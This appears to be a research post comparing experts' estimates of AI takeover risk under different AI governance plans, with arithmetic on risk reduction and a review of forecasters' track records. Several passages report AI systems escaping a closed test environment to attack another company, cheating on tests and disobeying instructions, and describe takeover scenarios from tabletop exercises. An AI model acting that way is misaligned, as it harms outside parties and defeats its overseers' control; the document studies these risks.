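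His evidence on persuasion is less encouraging. Ten-minute doorstep conversations, which he considers the best method tested, shift attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. He expects almost nothing from a single half-hour meeting with a minister's adviser, and argues for repeated contact from several independent sources. About 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, but he thinks only about three have gone much further. At that rate, shifting the probability by five points could take a lot of persuasion.

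He also considers whether political will might rise without advocacy. If so, advocacy adds little to the chance of Plan A, and people should work on the inspection technology that an agreement would need. Segerie replies that political will probably won't rise fast enough, and that basic inspection methods are already good enough to start with. In the formula, this means advocates would cause most of the shift from D to A. Greenblatt's estimates don't bear on that claim, because they are about how safe each plan is.

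Some people reject the argument much earlier. Segerie discusses Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who worries that governments will act too soon and lock in bad rules. Segerie thinks they disagree mainly because Ball has a low p(doom), and the arithmetic supports this explanation. For someone who puts takeover risk under Plan D at 2%, moving five percentage points of probability from Plan D to a perfectly safe plan would lower the overall risk by only 0.1 points. A small chance of locking in harmful regulation could easily outweigh that. Segerie, who puts takeover risk at about 50%, can accept a lot of clumsy regulation in return for a modest shift toward a safer plan.

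### Would Plan A itself cause the reduction?

Greenblatt's figures of 45% and 19% are conditional estimates for two different groups of possible worlds, those that end up racing and those that reach an agreement. The gap between them therefore doesn't measure the effect of Plan A, which is the difference the plan would make to the same world.

The two groups probably differ in other ways. Governments that can negotiate and enforce such an agreement are likely to have capable officials and tolerable relations with each other, and their companies may already take the danger seriously. These conditions would lower the risk somewhat even if the talks failed.

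That could produce Greenblatt's figures of 45% for Plan D and 19% for Plan A, as the following example shows. The other numbers are invented. Suppose competent worlds have a 29% takeover risk without an agreement and a 19% risk with one. Careless worlds never reach an agreement, and their risk is 49%. If one in five Plan D worlds is competent, the average risk under Plan D is 0.2 × 29% + 0.8 × 49% = 45%. A forecaster would then be right to give 45% for Plan D and 19% for Plan A, but the agreement lowers the risk by only 10 points in the worlds that can reach it. The other 16 points of the 26-point gap come from the higher risk in careless worlds, which race.

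The bias could also go the other way, making the agreement look less useful than it is. Perhaps governments will agree to slow down only after something frightening happens, such as a company catching its AI in a serious attempt to seize power. Alignment would tend to be unusually hard in those worlds, so the risk would already be higher before any agreement. If racing on in such a world carried a 60% risk and Plan A still brought it down to 19%, the agreement would reduce the risk by 41 percentage points, not 26.

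*AI 2040* partly addresses this problem by branching all its plans from the same point in 2029. The worlds share a history until then, so the comparison is fairer than one between a world that had been careful for years and one that hadn't. But people still behave differently after the branch. Under Plan A, the president calls for an end to the race and China accepts. Under Plan D, the president promises light regulation and wants to beat China to superintelligence. A forecaster who reads both versions will probably judge the leaders as well as the policies. Astral Codex Ten calls Plan A a wish list, so it probably assumes competent officials.

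Plan D is also only one of the things that could happen if Plan A fails, and Lifland gives it just a 25% chance. If the alternative to an agreement were domestic regulation, where he puts takeover risk at 55%, Plan A would lower the risk by 27 percentage points instead of 47. In the example with invented weights, the average risk across everything except Plan A is about 42%, so the agreement lowers risk by about 23 points, slightly less than the 26-point gap between Plans D and A.

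A campaign makes a difference only in borderline cases, where governments would otherwise have narrowly failed to agree. The resulting agreements are likely to be weaker than average, with reluctant members and more loopholes. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that people would probably solve alignment with enough time, but only if they did Plan A really well. If borderline agreements carried a 30% risk, moving five percentage points of probability from Plan D to them would lower the overall risk by about 0.8 points on Greenblatt's figures, instead of 1.3.

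Plan A's extra years and safety research should still lower the risk in both competent and careless worlds, and the policy can be worth recommending even if it causes only half of the gap in risk. To estimate its effect directly, each author could imagine one particular world just before the decision, with its leaders and companies fixed, and give the takeover risk under each choice.

### Plans without a comparison

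Most authors of minimal plans haven't given even two conditional estimates to subtract.

| Plan | Takeover risk if followed | Takeover risk in the same world without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris's plan, 2023 | 10–20% | No figure |
| Karnofsky's playbook, 2023 | No figure | Below about 90%, if safety work hardly grows |
| Herd's cheap plans, 2023 | No figure (about 50% p(doom) overall) | No figure |
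| Hobbhahn's two layers, 2025 | No figure | No figure |
| Shlegeris's ten employees, 2025 | No figure ("substantially" lower for their company) | No figure |
| Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap for Plan C, 2026 | "Arguably the most likely outcome" | No figure |

Shlegeris's 2023 plan omits only one number needed to calculate its risk reduction, which is the risk companies would have run without the plan. If that risk was 25%, the plan lowered it by 5 to 15 percentage points. If it was 60%, the plan lowered it by 40 to 50.

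Filling the gap in Shlegeris's figures with someone else's estimate would mostly measure how much the two people disagree. Subtracting the 10–20% risk for Shlegeris's plan from Greenblatt's 45% for Plan D gives a reduction of 25 to 35 percentage points, while using Lifland's 75% gives 55 to 65. Each person's estimates all depend on how hard that person thinks alignment is, so someone who thinks Plan D carries a 75% risk would probably not accept 10–20% for Shlegeris's plan either.

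People can rank the measures within a plan without knowing how much each one reduces the total risk. Hobbhahn, for example, can argue that secure weights matter more than a better safety culture. But a company deciding whether to accept three months' delay for his whole list needs to know the total reduction, and so does a donor choosing between his plan and a campaign for Plan A.

### Is the same reduction worth more on short timelines?

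Authors write minimal plans for short timelines, where the danger is greater and fewer people have had time to prepare. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that this doesn't mean extra work does the most good there, because reducing takeover risk by one percentage point may be worth more in some futures than in others.

The note compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Leverage is the good that a piece of work would do if one of these dates turned out to be right. For work against takeover, the formula is:

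leverage = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if AI doesn't take over

Preventing an AI takeover is worth less if the world then falls to a dictator or a war. The two authors, Mia and Will, each estimated the chance of getting past each of four such problems and multiplied the results. They assumed that a future is worth much only if it comes close to the best possible one. Each probability in the table assumes that AI hasn't taken over and that the world has got past the problems in the rows above.

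| Chance that (Mia / Will) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controls nearly all resources | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No war, pandemic or similar catastrophe ruins the future | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They don't go wrong when they reflect on their values or bargain with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
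| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Both authors prefer 2035 to 2027 or 2045. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, progress is likely to be so sudden that a few people could seize control. Mia puts the risk of such a coup at 22% if the US gains a decisive lead by 2027, compared with 10% in 2035. By 2045 the risk of a coup in the US is lower still, but she gives China a 50% chance of having the decisive lead and thinks extreme concentration of power would follow in about half of those cases.

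The 2035 value is 1.29 times the 2027 value for Mia and 1.54 times for Will. So people should concentrate on 2027 only if they could lower takeover risk by at least 29% more in 2027 than in 2035, by Mia's figures, or at least 54% more, by Will's. Suppose a hypothetical team could lower the risk by 2 percentage points in 2027 or 1.5 in 2035. The reduction would be a third larger in 2027, so the team should concentrate on 2027 according to Mia's figures and on 2035 according to Will's.

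Mia's published value of 0.14 for 2045 looks wrong, because her four probabilities for that year multiply to 0.16. Correcting it would cut the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75% on her figures, but wouldn't affect the comparison with 2027.

Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would meet the bar for 2027. The note also lists detailed plans for using existing safety techniques, which is roughly what minimal plans are, among the most valuable work on short timelines. Donors, by contrast, would find it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, but in a slower transition they might be able to hire large numbers of controllable AI systems as researchers.

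Resources also have longer to grow if AI arrives later. The note says that the effective altruism community, where a lot of this work began, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by two to six. But governments and other donors would also have longer to notice the problem, so there might be fewer good opportunities left.

The note tentatively recommends that people trying to improve the future in other ways focus on long timelines, because their work helps only if AI doesn't take over, and takeover is expected to be less likely then. Will's very low values for a future without takeover suggest that this work could matter a lot. His 2027 figure is 0.044, so lowering takeover risk by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.044, or 0.00044, to the expected value of the future. Raising that figure to 0.045 would add slightly more, 0.00055, if the chance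 of avoiding takeover is 55%, as Greenblatt thinks it is under Plan D. Neither calculation accounts for how hard the improvement would be to achieve.

Leverage also leaves out how likely each date is. If someone could lower takeover risk by one point on either timeline, the benefit would be larger for 2035, based on Mia's figures. But if they also thought 2027 was one and a half times as likely as 2035, the expected benefit would be larger for 2027.

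Mia and Will describe many of their probabilities as illegible guesses. They first expected longer timelines to lead to better futures, but changed their minds, partly because they had underestimated how much more influence China might have by 2045. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked short timelines first.

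## How have the estimates moved since 2024, and what moved them?

Among these authors, only Greenblatt has clearly revised a takeover estimate since 2024. According to Segerie, Greenblatt put the risk under Plan A, the verified slowdown, at about 7% in October 2025 and about 19% in July 2026. His figure for Plan D, the race, was about 45% both times. Shlegeris has changed his mind about how hard alignment is and how much companies will do about it. Kokotajlo has changed his mind about when powerful AI will arrive and, it seems, about whether governments will slow it down. Neither has said how this affected his estimate of takeover risk.

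The table lists the estimates that seven of the authors have given since the start of 2024. An empty cell means that no estimate of that kind was found.

| Author | Date | Estimate | Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Mid-2025 | About 35% | "Misaligned AI takeover" | None |
| Greenblatt | Mid-2025 | About 50% | Something goes "catastrophically wrong", takeover included | None |
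| Greenblatt | October 2025 | About 7%; about 45% | Takeover | Plan A; Plan D |
| Greenblatt | July 2026 | About 19%; about 45% | Takeover | Plan A; Plan D |
| Greenblatt | July 2026 | About 20% | Misaligned takeover | Plan C, as told in *AI 2040* |
| Shlegeris | | | | |
| Kokotajlo | 2024 | 70% (attributed to him) | "P(doom)" | None |
| Kokotajlo | July 2026 | About 15% | "Total catastrophe" | Plan A |
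| Kokotajlo | July 2026 | About 70%; 90% | Misaligned takeover | Plan C, as told; Plan D |
| Kokotajlo | July 2026 | "More likely than not" | AIs "turn on us" | Current conditions |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | "Most likely" | People lose control of AI | Companies race and let AI improve itself |
| Lifland | July 2026 | 28% to 75% | Misaligned takeover | Plan A to Plan D |
| Larsen | July 2026 | About 70% | Misaligned takeover | Plan C, as told |
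| Hobbhahn | January 2025 | "Very likely", later softened | Catastrophe | A company omits any of his Layer 1 measures |
| Herd | Undated | "The 50% range" | P(doom), which he ties to human survival | None |

Kokotajlo's 70% figures from 2024 and 2026 are estimates of different things, so the match doesn't show that his view has stayed the same. The 2024 figure is a p(doom) that other people attribute to him, and it covers all the ways events might go. The 2026 figure is the chance of takeover in a particular scenario, in which the leading company pauses briefly.

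Kokotajlo has recently described the overall danger without giving a number of his own. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he said it was more likely than not that AIs would turn on people under current conditions. A week later, in Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040 Plan A*, he called loss of control the most likely result of racing, and added that even the 10% risk some other people believe in would be pretty scary. These remarks are consistent with his earlier estimate of 70%, but also with a lower one, such as 55%.

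Herd's undated "50% range" matches what he wrote in 2023, so his estimate may not have changed either. Lifland and Larsen gave their figures in a single month, so there are no earlier figures to compare them with.

### Greenblatt's estimate for Plan A

Segerie thanks Greenblatt for comments on the post that relays these figures, so Greenblatt had a chance to correct them, though he may not have checked each one. Segerie describes the earlier pair as tentative and mentions the update in a footnote, but quotes no reason for it. He adds that the larger reduction, from 45% to 7%, requires a near-ideal Plan A.

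If so, Greenblatt may have answered a different question the second time. The 7% would be the risk if governments carry out Plan A about as well as anyone could hope, and the 19% would be an average over good and bad attempts. For example, if two thirds of attempts are near-ideal and still carry a 7% risk, the average is 19% when the remaining third carry a 43% risk. That is almost the same as his figure for the race, which would make sense if most bad attempts end with the agreement collapsing and the race resuming. On these assumptions, the change of definition could account for the whole rise from 7% to 19%, without any change in his beliefs.

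Some bad agreements might even be more dangerous than no agreement, because data centres keep growing while the agreement lasts. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about ten times as fast. If going from automated AI research to superintelligence would have taken a year before the deal, it might take five weeks after a hundredfold increase, unless governments destroyed the new computing power in time.

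Kokotajlo thinks Plan A is most likely to fail because a regulator wrongly concludes that a dangerous AI is safe and approves it, probably in the early years, before regulators and scientists have had much practice. He ranks a breakdown of the deal second.

The AI Futures Project has also seen Plan A fail in its tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and the AIs themselves. About ten of its roughly 100 exercises began with the US and China already interested in something like Plan A, and these went much better on average than the rest. Roughly twice, though, the players limited computing power without monitoring what it was used for. Few people could work with the AIs, and after several years the players had made little progress on alignment. A new administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another game, people solved alignment, but the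 American president made himself dictator and divided the world with China's leader, which counts as a catastrophe but not as an AI takeover.

Two takeovers in about ten games is close to 19%, but this is probably a coincidence. With so few games, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. The person playing the AIs also decides whether they are aligned, so the games aren't evidence of how hard alignment is. They are more useful as examples of what a mediocre Plan A might look like.

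The plan may have changed too. Segerie describes the earlier Plan A only as a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. The version in *AI 2040* is much more specific. Greenblatt may think this version is riskier than the agreement he had in mind in 2025, or he may have noticed new problems when he and his co-authors worked through the details. Kokotajlo says that many plans fail, or at least reveal unexpected problems, when people examine them this closely.

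*AI 2040* describes a very good attempt. Astral Codex Ten says America "makes only good choices" in it, while other countries behave as they naturally would and try to thwart America when they have a reason to. If Greenblatt's 19% applied to that story alone, he would expect nearly one attempt in five to end in takeover even when the American government does everything right. The same figure would be much less gloomy if it also covered attempts with incompetent presidents and badly drafted agreements.

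A third explanation is that Greenblatt now thinks alignment is harder. This fits the numbers less well, because a harder problem should also make the race more dangerous, and he left his Plan D estimate at about 45%. He could also have come to expect more safety work from racing companies, offsetting the added difficulty under Plan D, but that is an assumption the change of definition doesn't need.

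Greenblatt nearly tripled his risk figure for Plan A, adding 12 percentage points, but this should have had little effect on his overall estimate. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the *AI 2040* authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. At those odds, the 12 extra points raise the overall risk by only 0.6 to 2.4 points. Greenblatt's overall estimate was about 35% in mid-2025 and could still be close to that.

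### A more solvable problem and less willing companies

In the remark Segerie quotes about 40 known measures, Shlegeris says he finds misalignment easier to fix than he did five years earlier but is far more pessimistic about what companies will do. Segerie doesn't date the remark, so the earlier view could be from 2020 or 2021. By early 2023, Shlegeris already found it quite plausible that AI would take over because the people in charge had barely tried to stop it, so at least part of his pessimism about companies predates 2024.

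These two changes push an overall estimate in opposite directions, so they can cancel out. In an invented example, a researcher once gave companies a 70% chance of making a serious effort. She put takeover risk at 40% if they did and 60% if they didn't, so her overall estimate was 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 46%. She now thinks the risk would be 10% with a serious effort and 50% without one, but gives companies only a 10% chance of making the effort. Her overall estimate is now 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 50%, which is still 46%.

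Her total estimate is the same, but her advice should be very different. She used to think that persuading a company to make a serious effort lowered the risk by 20 percentage points, and she now thinks it lowers the risk by 40. Segerie therefore finds the remark useful for his case that political will is the bottleneck.

Shlegeris hasn't publicly updated his 2023 estimates. His 10–20% estimate assumes companies follow a plan like his, so more optimism about known measures should lower it, but doubts about whether companies will use them shouldn't affect it. His overall estimate of about 25% depends on both, so it could have moved either way.

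In his podcast with Greenblatt, Shlegeris recalled believing, around 2010, that the future would be very good as long as AI didn't kill everyone. He no longer expects this, and considers several other dangers about as important as AI takeover, or more so, including a small group of people seizing power and humanity making terrible use of a future it still controls. Greenblatt described a fairly fortunate world in which people stay in control, remain basically sane and live in countries about as democratic as France. His rough guess was that it would achieve only 10–20% of the possible value, mostly because people wouldn't think very hard about what to do with the resources of space.

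Greenblatt doesn't count such a future as a catastrophe, so it isn't part of his 50%. Another forecaster might count it, on the grounds that most of the possible value has been lost. She could then raise her p(doom) from 50% to 90% after a conversation like this one without changing her mind about AI. Takeover estimates are easier to compare over time because they depend less on what someone hopes for the far future.

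### Shorter, longer and shorter again

Kokotajlo's timelines have moved more visibly than his risk estimates. His median date for the full automation of AI research was 2027 when he and his colleagues started writing the scenario *AI 2027*, and 2028 when they published it in spring 2025. It moved to 2030 towards the end of 2025 and was back to 2028 by the summer of 2026, meaning he thought there was a 50% chance of full automation by the end of that year. He told Lawfare that it would probably not happen by the end of 2027 but would probably have happened by 2030.

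The AI Futures Project's April 2026 update graphs these changes alongside Lifland's. Its August update is subtitled "Uplift and revenue", where uplift means how much AI speeds up people's work. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded shortly before, Kokotajlo explained why revenue matters. An AI that could do almost every job might eventually earn about $40 trillion a year, but companies would have this AI well before earning close to that, since they would still need to build enough computers and get customers to adopt it. Kokotajlo doesn't expect Anthropic's revenue to keep growing at its recent rate, which would take it to $10 trillion in two years. But even if revenue only tripled each year, as OpenAI's roughly has, it would reach very high levels in the early 2030s.

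Kokotajlo also relies on the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete on its own, measured by how long they take people. The testing organisation METR has found that this length has grown exponentially for years. *AI 2027* predicted that growth would become faster than exponential. Kokotajlo thinks this is happening, although it is hard to confirm because METR's tests are too easy to measure the newest models reliably.

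Some evidence hasn't changed Kokotajlo's mind. Kevin Frazier, who hosts the Lawfare programme, mentioned research by Sayash Kapoor and others suggesting that AI is still poor at coming up with creative research ideas. Kokotajlo replied that in *AI 2027* AI doesn't become good at this until mid-2027, so the lack of this ability in mid-2026 doesn't mean much.

Shorter timelines don't necessarily raise the estimated risk under a particular plan, because Lifland's comparison assumes that somebody attempts each plan from early 2029. Timelines matter more for whether anyone gets to start. *AI 2040* has the US and China reach their agreement in 2029, but Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that companies will have automated AI research before then. This is one reason he now wants the US to regulate its own companies first and invite China to do the same, instead of waiting for a joint deal.

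To estimate the size of this effect, suppose governments have a 30% chance of agreeing to Plan A if nobody has automated AI research by the end of 2028, and no chance otherwise. With Kokotajlo's current timeline, the overall chance of Plan A is 15%. If he thought there was only a 30% chance of automation by that date, it would be 21%. On Greenblatt's figures, moving those six percentage points of probability from the race to Plan A would lower the overall risk by about 1.6 percentage points. This leaves out other benefits of more time, such as more alignment research before the dangerous period begins.

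Greenblatt has had longer timelines than Kokotajlo. In 2025, he gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to automate AI research within four years and a 50% chance within eight, which puts his median around 2033. Segerie doesn't connect either of Greenblatt's Plan A figures to a date, so there is no good reason to attribute the revision to timelines.

### After the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and data. In a conversation with Kokotajlo on 3 August, Frazier said that Kokotajlo had since raised the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered the chance of Plan D from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo didn't dispute the numbers, but he didn't state or explain them himself.

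These numbers are the chances that each plan happens, not estimates of takeover risk, but changing them would change his overall risk estimate even if he thought each plan was as dangerous as before. Taking ten points from Plan D, which has a 90% takeover risk, removes 9 percentage points of overall risk. Three of the ten points go to Plan A, which adds back less than one. If the other seven go to plans about as dangerous as Plan C, at 70%, they add back almost five. His overall estimate would then fall by a little over 3 points.

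Kokotajlo became less worried after an AI attacked a company. The attack gave other people a reason to act, and he didn't think it revealed much about alignment that he didn't already know. AIs had disobeyed instructions, cheated on tests and hacked out of closed environments before, and this incident combined these behaviours in one real event. He thought the AI was probably just pursuing a high score on its test, a goal that would take it a day or less to achieve. He expects later systems to run whole companies and pursue goals over years, and to fail on a similar scale.

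Frazier linked the new numbers to the attack, but Kokotajlo also mentioned a petition that had encouraged him. About 1,000 employees of AI companies signed it after *AI 2040* appeared, calling for governments to be able to slow AI development and coordinate this with other countries. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the petition, and that until recently the companies had basically been planning to follow Plan D. He didn't say how much the petition changed his numbers.

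Segerie's experience is a reason to be cautious about this kind of revision. Earlier in 2026, the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed governments. When Segerie met ministers' staff afterwards, he found that Mythos made it easier to bring up cyberattacks, but the discussion went no further, and some asked whether it was all hype. He argues that an incident changes policy only if officials already understand what it is a warning of and can see an obvious next step. The Hugging Face attack is much closer to a real loss of control than Mythos was, so it may do more to change policy, but the three-point rise in the chance of Plan A assumes that it will.

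None of the seven authors appears to have published a new takeover estimate since the attack, even after the training pauses of August and September and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. If the pauses and Amodei's call change anyone's estimates, they will probably first change the chances of Plans A, C and D, as the attack seems to have done for Kokotajlo. An author could become noticeably more hopeful overall and still give the same takeover risk for every plan.

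## How far can these estimates be trusted?

Estimates of the chance of an AI takeover can't be checked the way weather forecasts can. Meteorologists make many forecasts, so they can check whether it rained on about 30% of the days they gave a 30% chance of rain. An AI takeover can happen at most once, and if it did, people might not be able to assess the estimates afterwards.

Conditional estimates are even harder to check. Lifland gave takeover risks for five levels of effort, from Plan D to Plan A. At most one of these will happen in full, so no one will be able to test his estimates for the others.

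Whichever plan is followed, the outcome will be only a weak test of the estimates for it. If the world races, as in Plan D, and AI doesn't take over, that will be a result to which Greenblatt gave a 55% chance and Kokotajlo 10%. Someone who had trusted them equally should then be about 85% confident that Greenblatt's estimate was the better one. If governments follow Plan A and AI doesn't take over, the evidence will be much weaker. Greenblatt gave that result an 81% chance and Lifland 72%, so someone who had trusted those two equally should move only from 50% to 53% in Greenblatt's favor. Plan A also runs until about 2040, so even this evidence would take years to arrive.

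A forecast with an early deadline can be checked sooner, but the check is not much more informative. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a 0.5% chance that people would irreversibly lose control of some AI systems by the end of the year. She meant systems that no person or organisation controls, and that even a highly coordinated effort by the US military couldn't destroy or bring back under control. If this doesn't happen by the end of the year, that outcome will be consistent with her forecast, but it would also be consistent with a forecast of 5%.

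### Forecasts that can be scored

The authors have also made forecasts that resolve within a year or two. The website AI Digest ran a contest on how far AI would progress by December 2025. Greenblatt came second among 413 entries, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Lifland reports in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that Larsen came 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. Lifland kept his own rank anonymous because he was in charge of resolving the questions and had chosen the scoring method.

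Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
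| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Forecasters predicted AI's results on most ability tests well, but were worse at predicting how AI would affect the world. For revenue, 111 of them gave ranges they thought were 80% likely to contain the answer, but only 58% of the ranges did. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI's rating of how much its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons would rise from "medium" to "high", and it did.

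Second place is impressive, but only ten questions counted, and the same few AI models determined several of the answers. With hundreds of entries, some of the people near the top will have been lucky as well as skilled. Cotra came third. In January 2026 she forecast that by the end of the year the best AI could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), her forecast looked clearly too conservative.

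The AI Futures Project has also graded *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the group found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. For example, OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the forecast of $18 billion, but the best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5% instead of the predicted 85%.

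By August, in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group put the pace at 70–90%. Some of that rise may come from dropping its older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, from the count. The group also listed several wrong predictions. China's government hadn't merged the country's AI projects, and the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario predicted. The largest error was about how much the public would care about AI.

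Forecasters who grade themselves make many choices, and here those choices affected the result. In February, averaging all the individual predictions would have given 75%. To the group's credit, it preferred a method that gave a lower figure, because nearly half of those predictions were about computing power. A commenter in *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* fairly objects to the praise for the scenario on the grounds that its forecasts for mid-2025 looked only a few months ahead.

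### Does a good record carry over to takeover risk?

These authors have shown that they can forecast the speed of AI progress better than most, and that skill should carry over a little to estimating catastrophe risk. Faster progress leaves people less time to prepare, and someone who weighs evidence well on the speed of progress probably weighs it well on related questions too. Kokotajlo and Larsen also did better than most contestants at forecasting how much the public would worry about AI, which affects political will.

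But nobody can tell from the contest results which takeover estimate to believe. Greenblatt and Larsen both finished in the top 16. For the same Plan C story, Greenblatt put the takeover risk at about 20% and Larsen put it at about 70%, so at least one of them must be badly wrong. The contest also didn't favour one general view of AI over another. Epoch AI found that people who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 scored slightly worse than people who expected it later, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

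None of the questions was about whether an AI had the goals its makers intended. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* points out that forecasters can rigorously grade claims about ability but can't grade the claim that a model is aligned "until something goes properly wrong". This matters because the authors seem to disagree mostly about how hard alignment is.

Another comment there quotes Scott Alexander on an earlier model by Cotra, which forecast when transformative AI would arrive. She came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power they would get for the money. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, the input she had said she was least sure of, and the real figure was about 200%. That error, along with a few smaller ones in the same direction, was enough to make the forecast inaccurate. A wrong guess about the difficulty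 of alignment could easily do the same to a takeover estimate, and nobody has yet measured that difficulty.

Even the AI Futures Project's timelines are becoming harder to score. Since August, the group has assumed in its forecasts that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The group reasonably thinks this is more informative than guessing how much of a slowdown there will be. But if powerful AI arrives later than forecast, the group could say that this assumption didn't hold, and this summer's training pauses make that a real possibility.

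### What other groups estimate

People outside this small group have mostly given much lower estimates. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts on various global risks and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The medians were 12% and about 2% for a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

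Greenblatt's 45% for Plan D is not directly comparable to the superforecasters' 0.38%, because it includes takeovers that people survive and assumes that companies race. The closest match is the AI Futures Project's 10–30% chance that misaligned AI kills everyone, which also seems to be an overall estimate. The low end of that range is still about three times the experts' median and 26 times the superforecasters'.

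The 2100 deadline explains little of the remaining gap between the authors' estimates and the superforecasters'. The authors expect dangerous AI long before then, so a deadline would hardly lower their estimates, though it might lower a superforecaster's. If a superforecaster thought superintelligence had a one in four chance of arriving by 2100, her 0.38% estimate would imply a risk of about 1.5% if it did arrive. That is still far below 10%, so she and the authors would disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

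The tournament is old, and its participants underestimated how fast AI would progress. The median expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. It happened in 2025. Epoch AI mentions a later study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI could help people with dangerous biology. If some tournament participants gave low extinction risks because they thought powerful AI was far away, those estimates should be raised. But how well someone predicted the speed of AI progress doesn't show whether they are right about alignment, and this applies to Greenblatt as well as to the participants.

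The institute has since started asking experts the same kinds of questions repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a panel that forecasts AI's abilities, adoption and effects. Repeated forecasts should gradually show whose general view of AI is more accurate, although, like the contest, they can't be used to score the takeover estimates.

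AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences, asks about an outcome closer to takeover. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5%. When the question specified that this would happen because people couldn't control AI, the median was 10%. No one person could consistently give the second outcome a higher chance, because it is part of the first. Different people answered the two versions, and the change in wording was apparently enough to double the median, which shows how unstable such answers can be. AI Impacts has since published a newer survey, in September 2026.

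Greenblatt's overall estimate of about 35% for takeover is three and a half to seven times those medians. Differences in the outcome being estimated can't explain much of that gap, because both questions include permanent loss of control. Who answers matters more, because most AI researchers don't study takeover, and most people who do were already worried about it. The contestants in the AI Digest survey, recruited mainly through social media and the website's newsletter, were between these two groups. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI better than humans at everything would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction.

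We can't tell which side is right from how each side's members were selected. Specialists have thought about the arguments for longer, but people who found those arguments unconvincing rarely became specialists.

### Critics who think the danger is exaggerated

The journalist Timothy B. Lee found *AI 2040* so implausible that he struggled to know where to start. He thinks people who believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful can't argue productively with skeptics like him, because each side relies on intuitions that baffle the other.

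In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that superintelligence probably is coming soon, and that a sufficiently advanced AI could in practice do everything Lee doubts it can do. But he admits that he hasn't found an argument that persuades people who share Lee's view. He adds that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A and say so plainly. Alexander similarly concedes in Astral Codex Ten that if AI brings only a few nice innovations in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything".

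These replies show where the disagreement with Lee lies, but they don't refute him. Someone who thought there was only a 20% chance of AI capable of taking over could accept Greenblatt's 45% estimate for a race to build it and still put the risk from racing at 9%. Lee would presumably lower the 45% too, since he doubts that even a very intelligent AI would be that powerful.

Andy Masley, who reviewed *AI 2040* before its release, says he has no idea whether AI will advance extremely fast, whether alignment is very difficult, or whether AI can easily replace people throughout the economy. But given those assumptions and good government, he was surprised at how hard it was to find flaws in the conclusions. His review therefore gives some support to the scenario as a conditional forecast, but not to its premises.

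### Critics who think the plans are too dangerous

Other critics think the authors are too hopeful. They want a full pause, either because Plan A has technical flaws or because alignment is too hard to solve in the time it allows. One of them, Soares, expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers. As Mowshowitz puts it, these critics' best argument is that Plan A would succeed in too few of the scenarios that would otherwise end badly. He calls this a strong objection.

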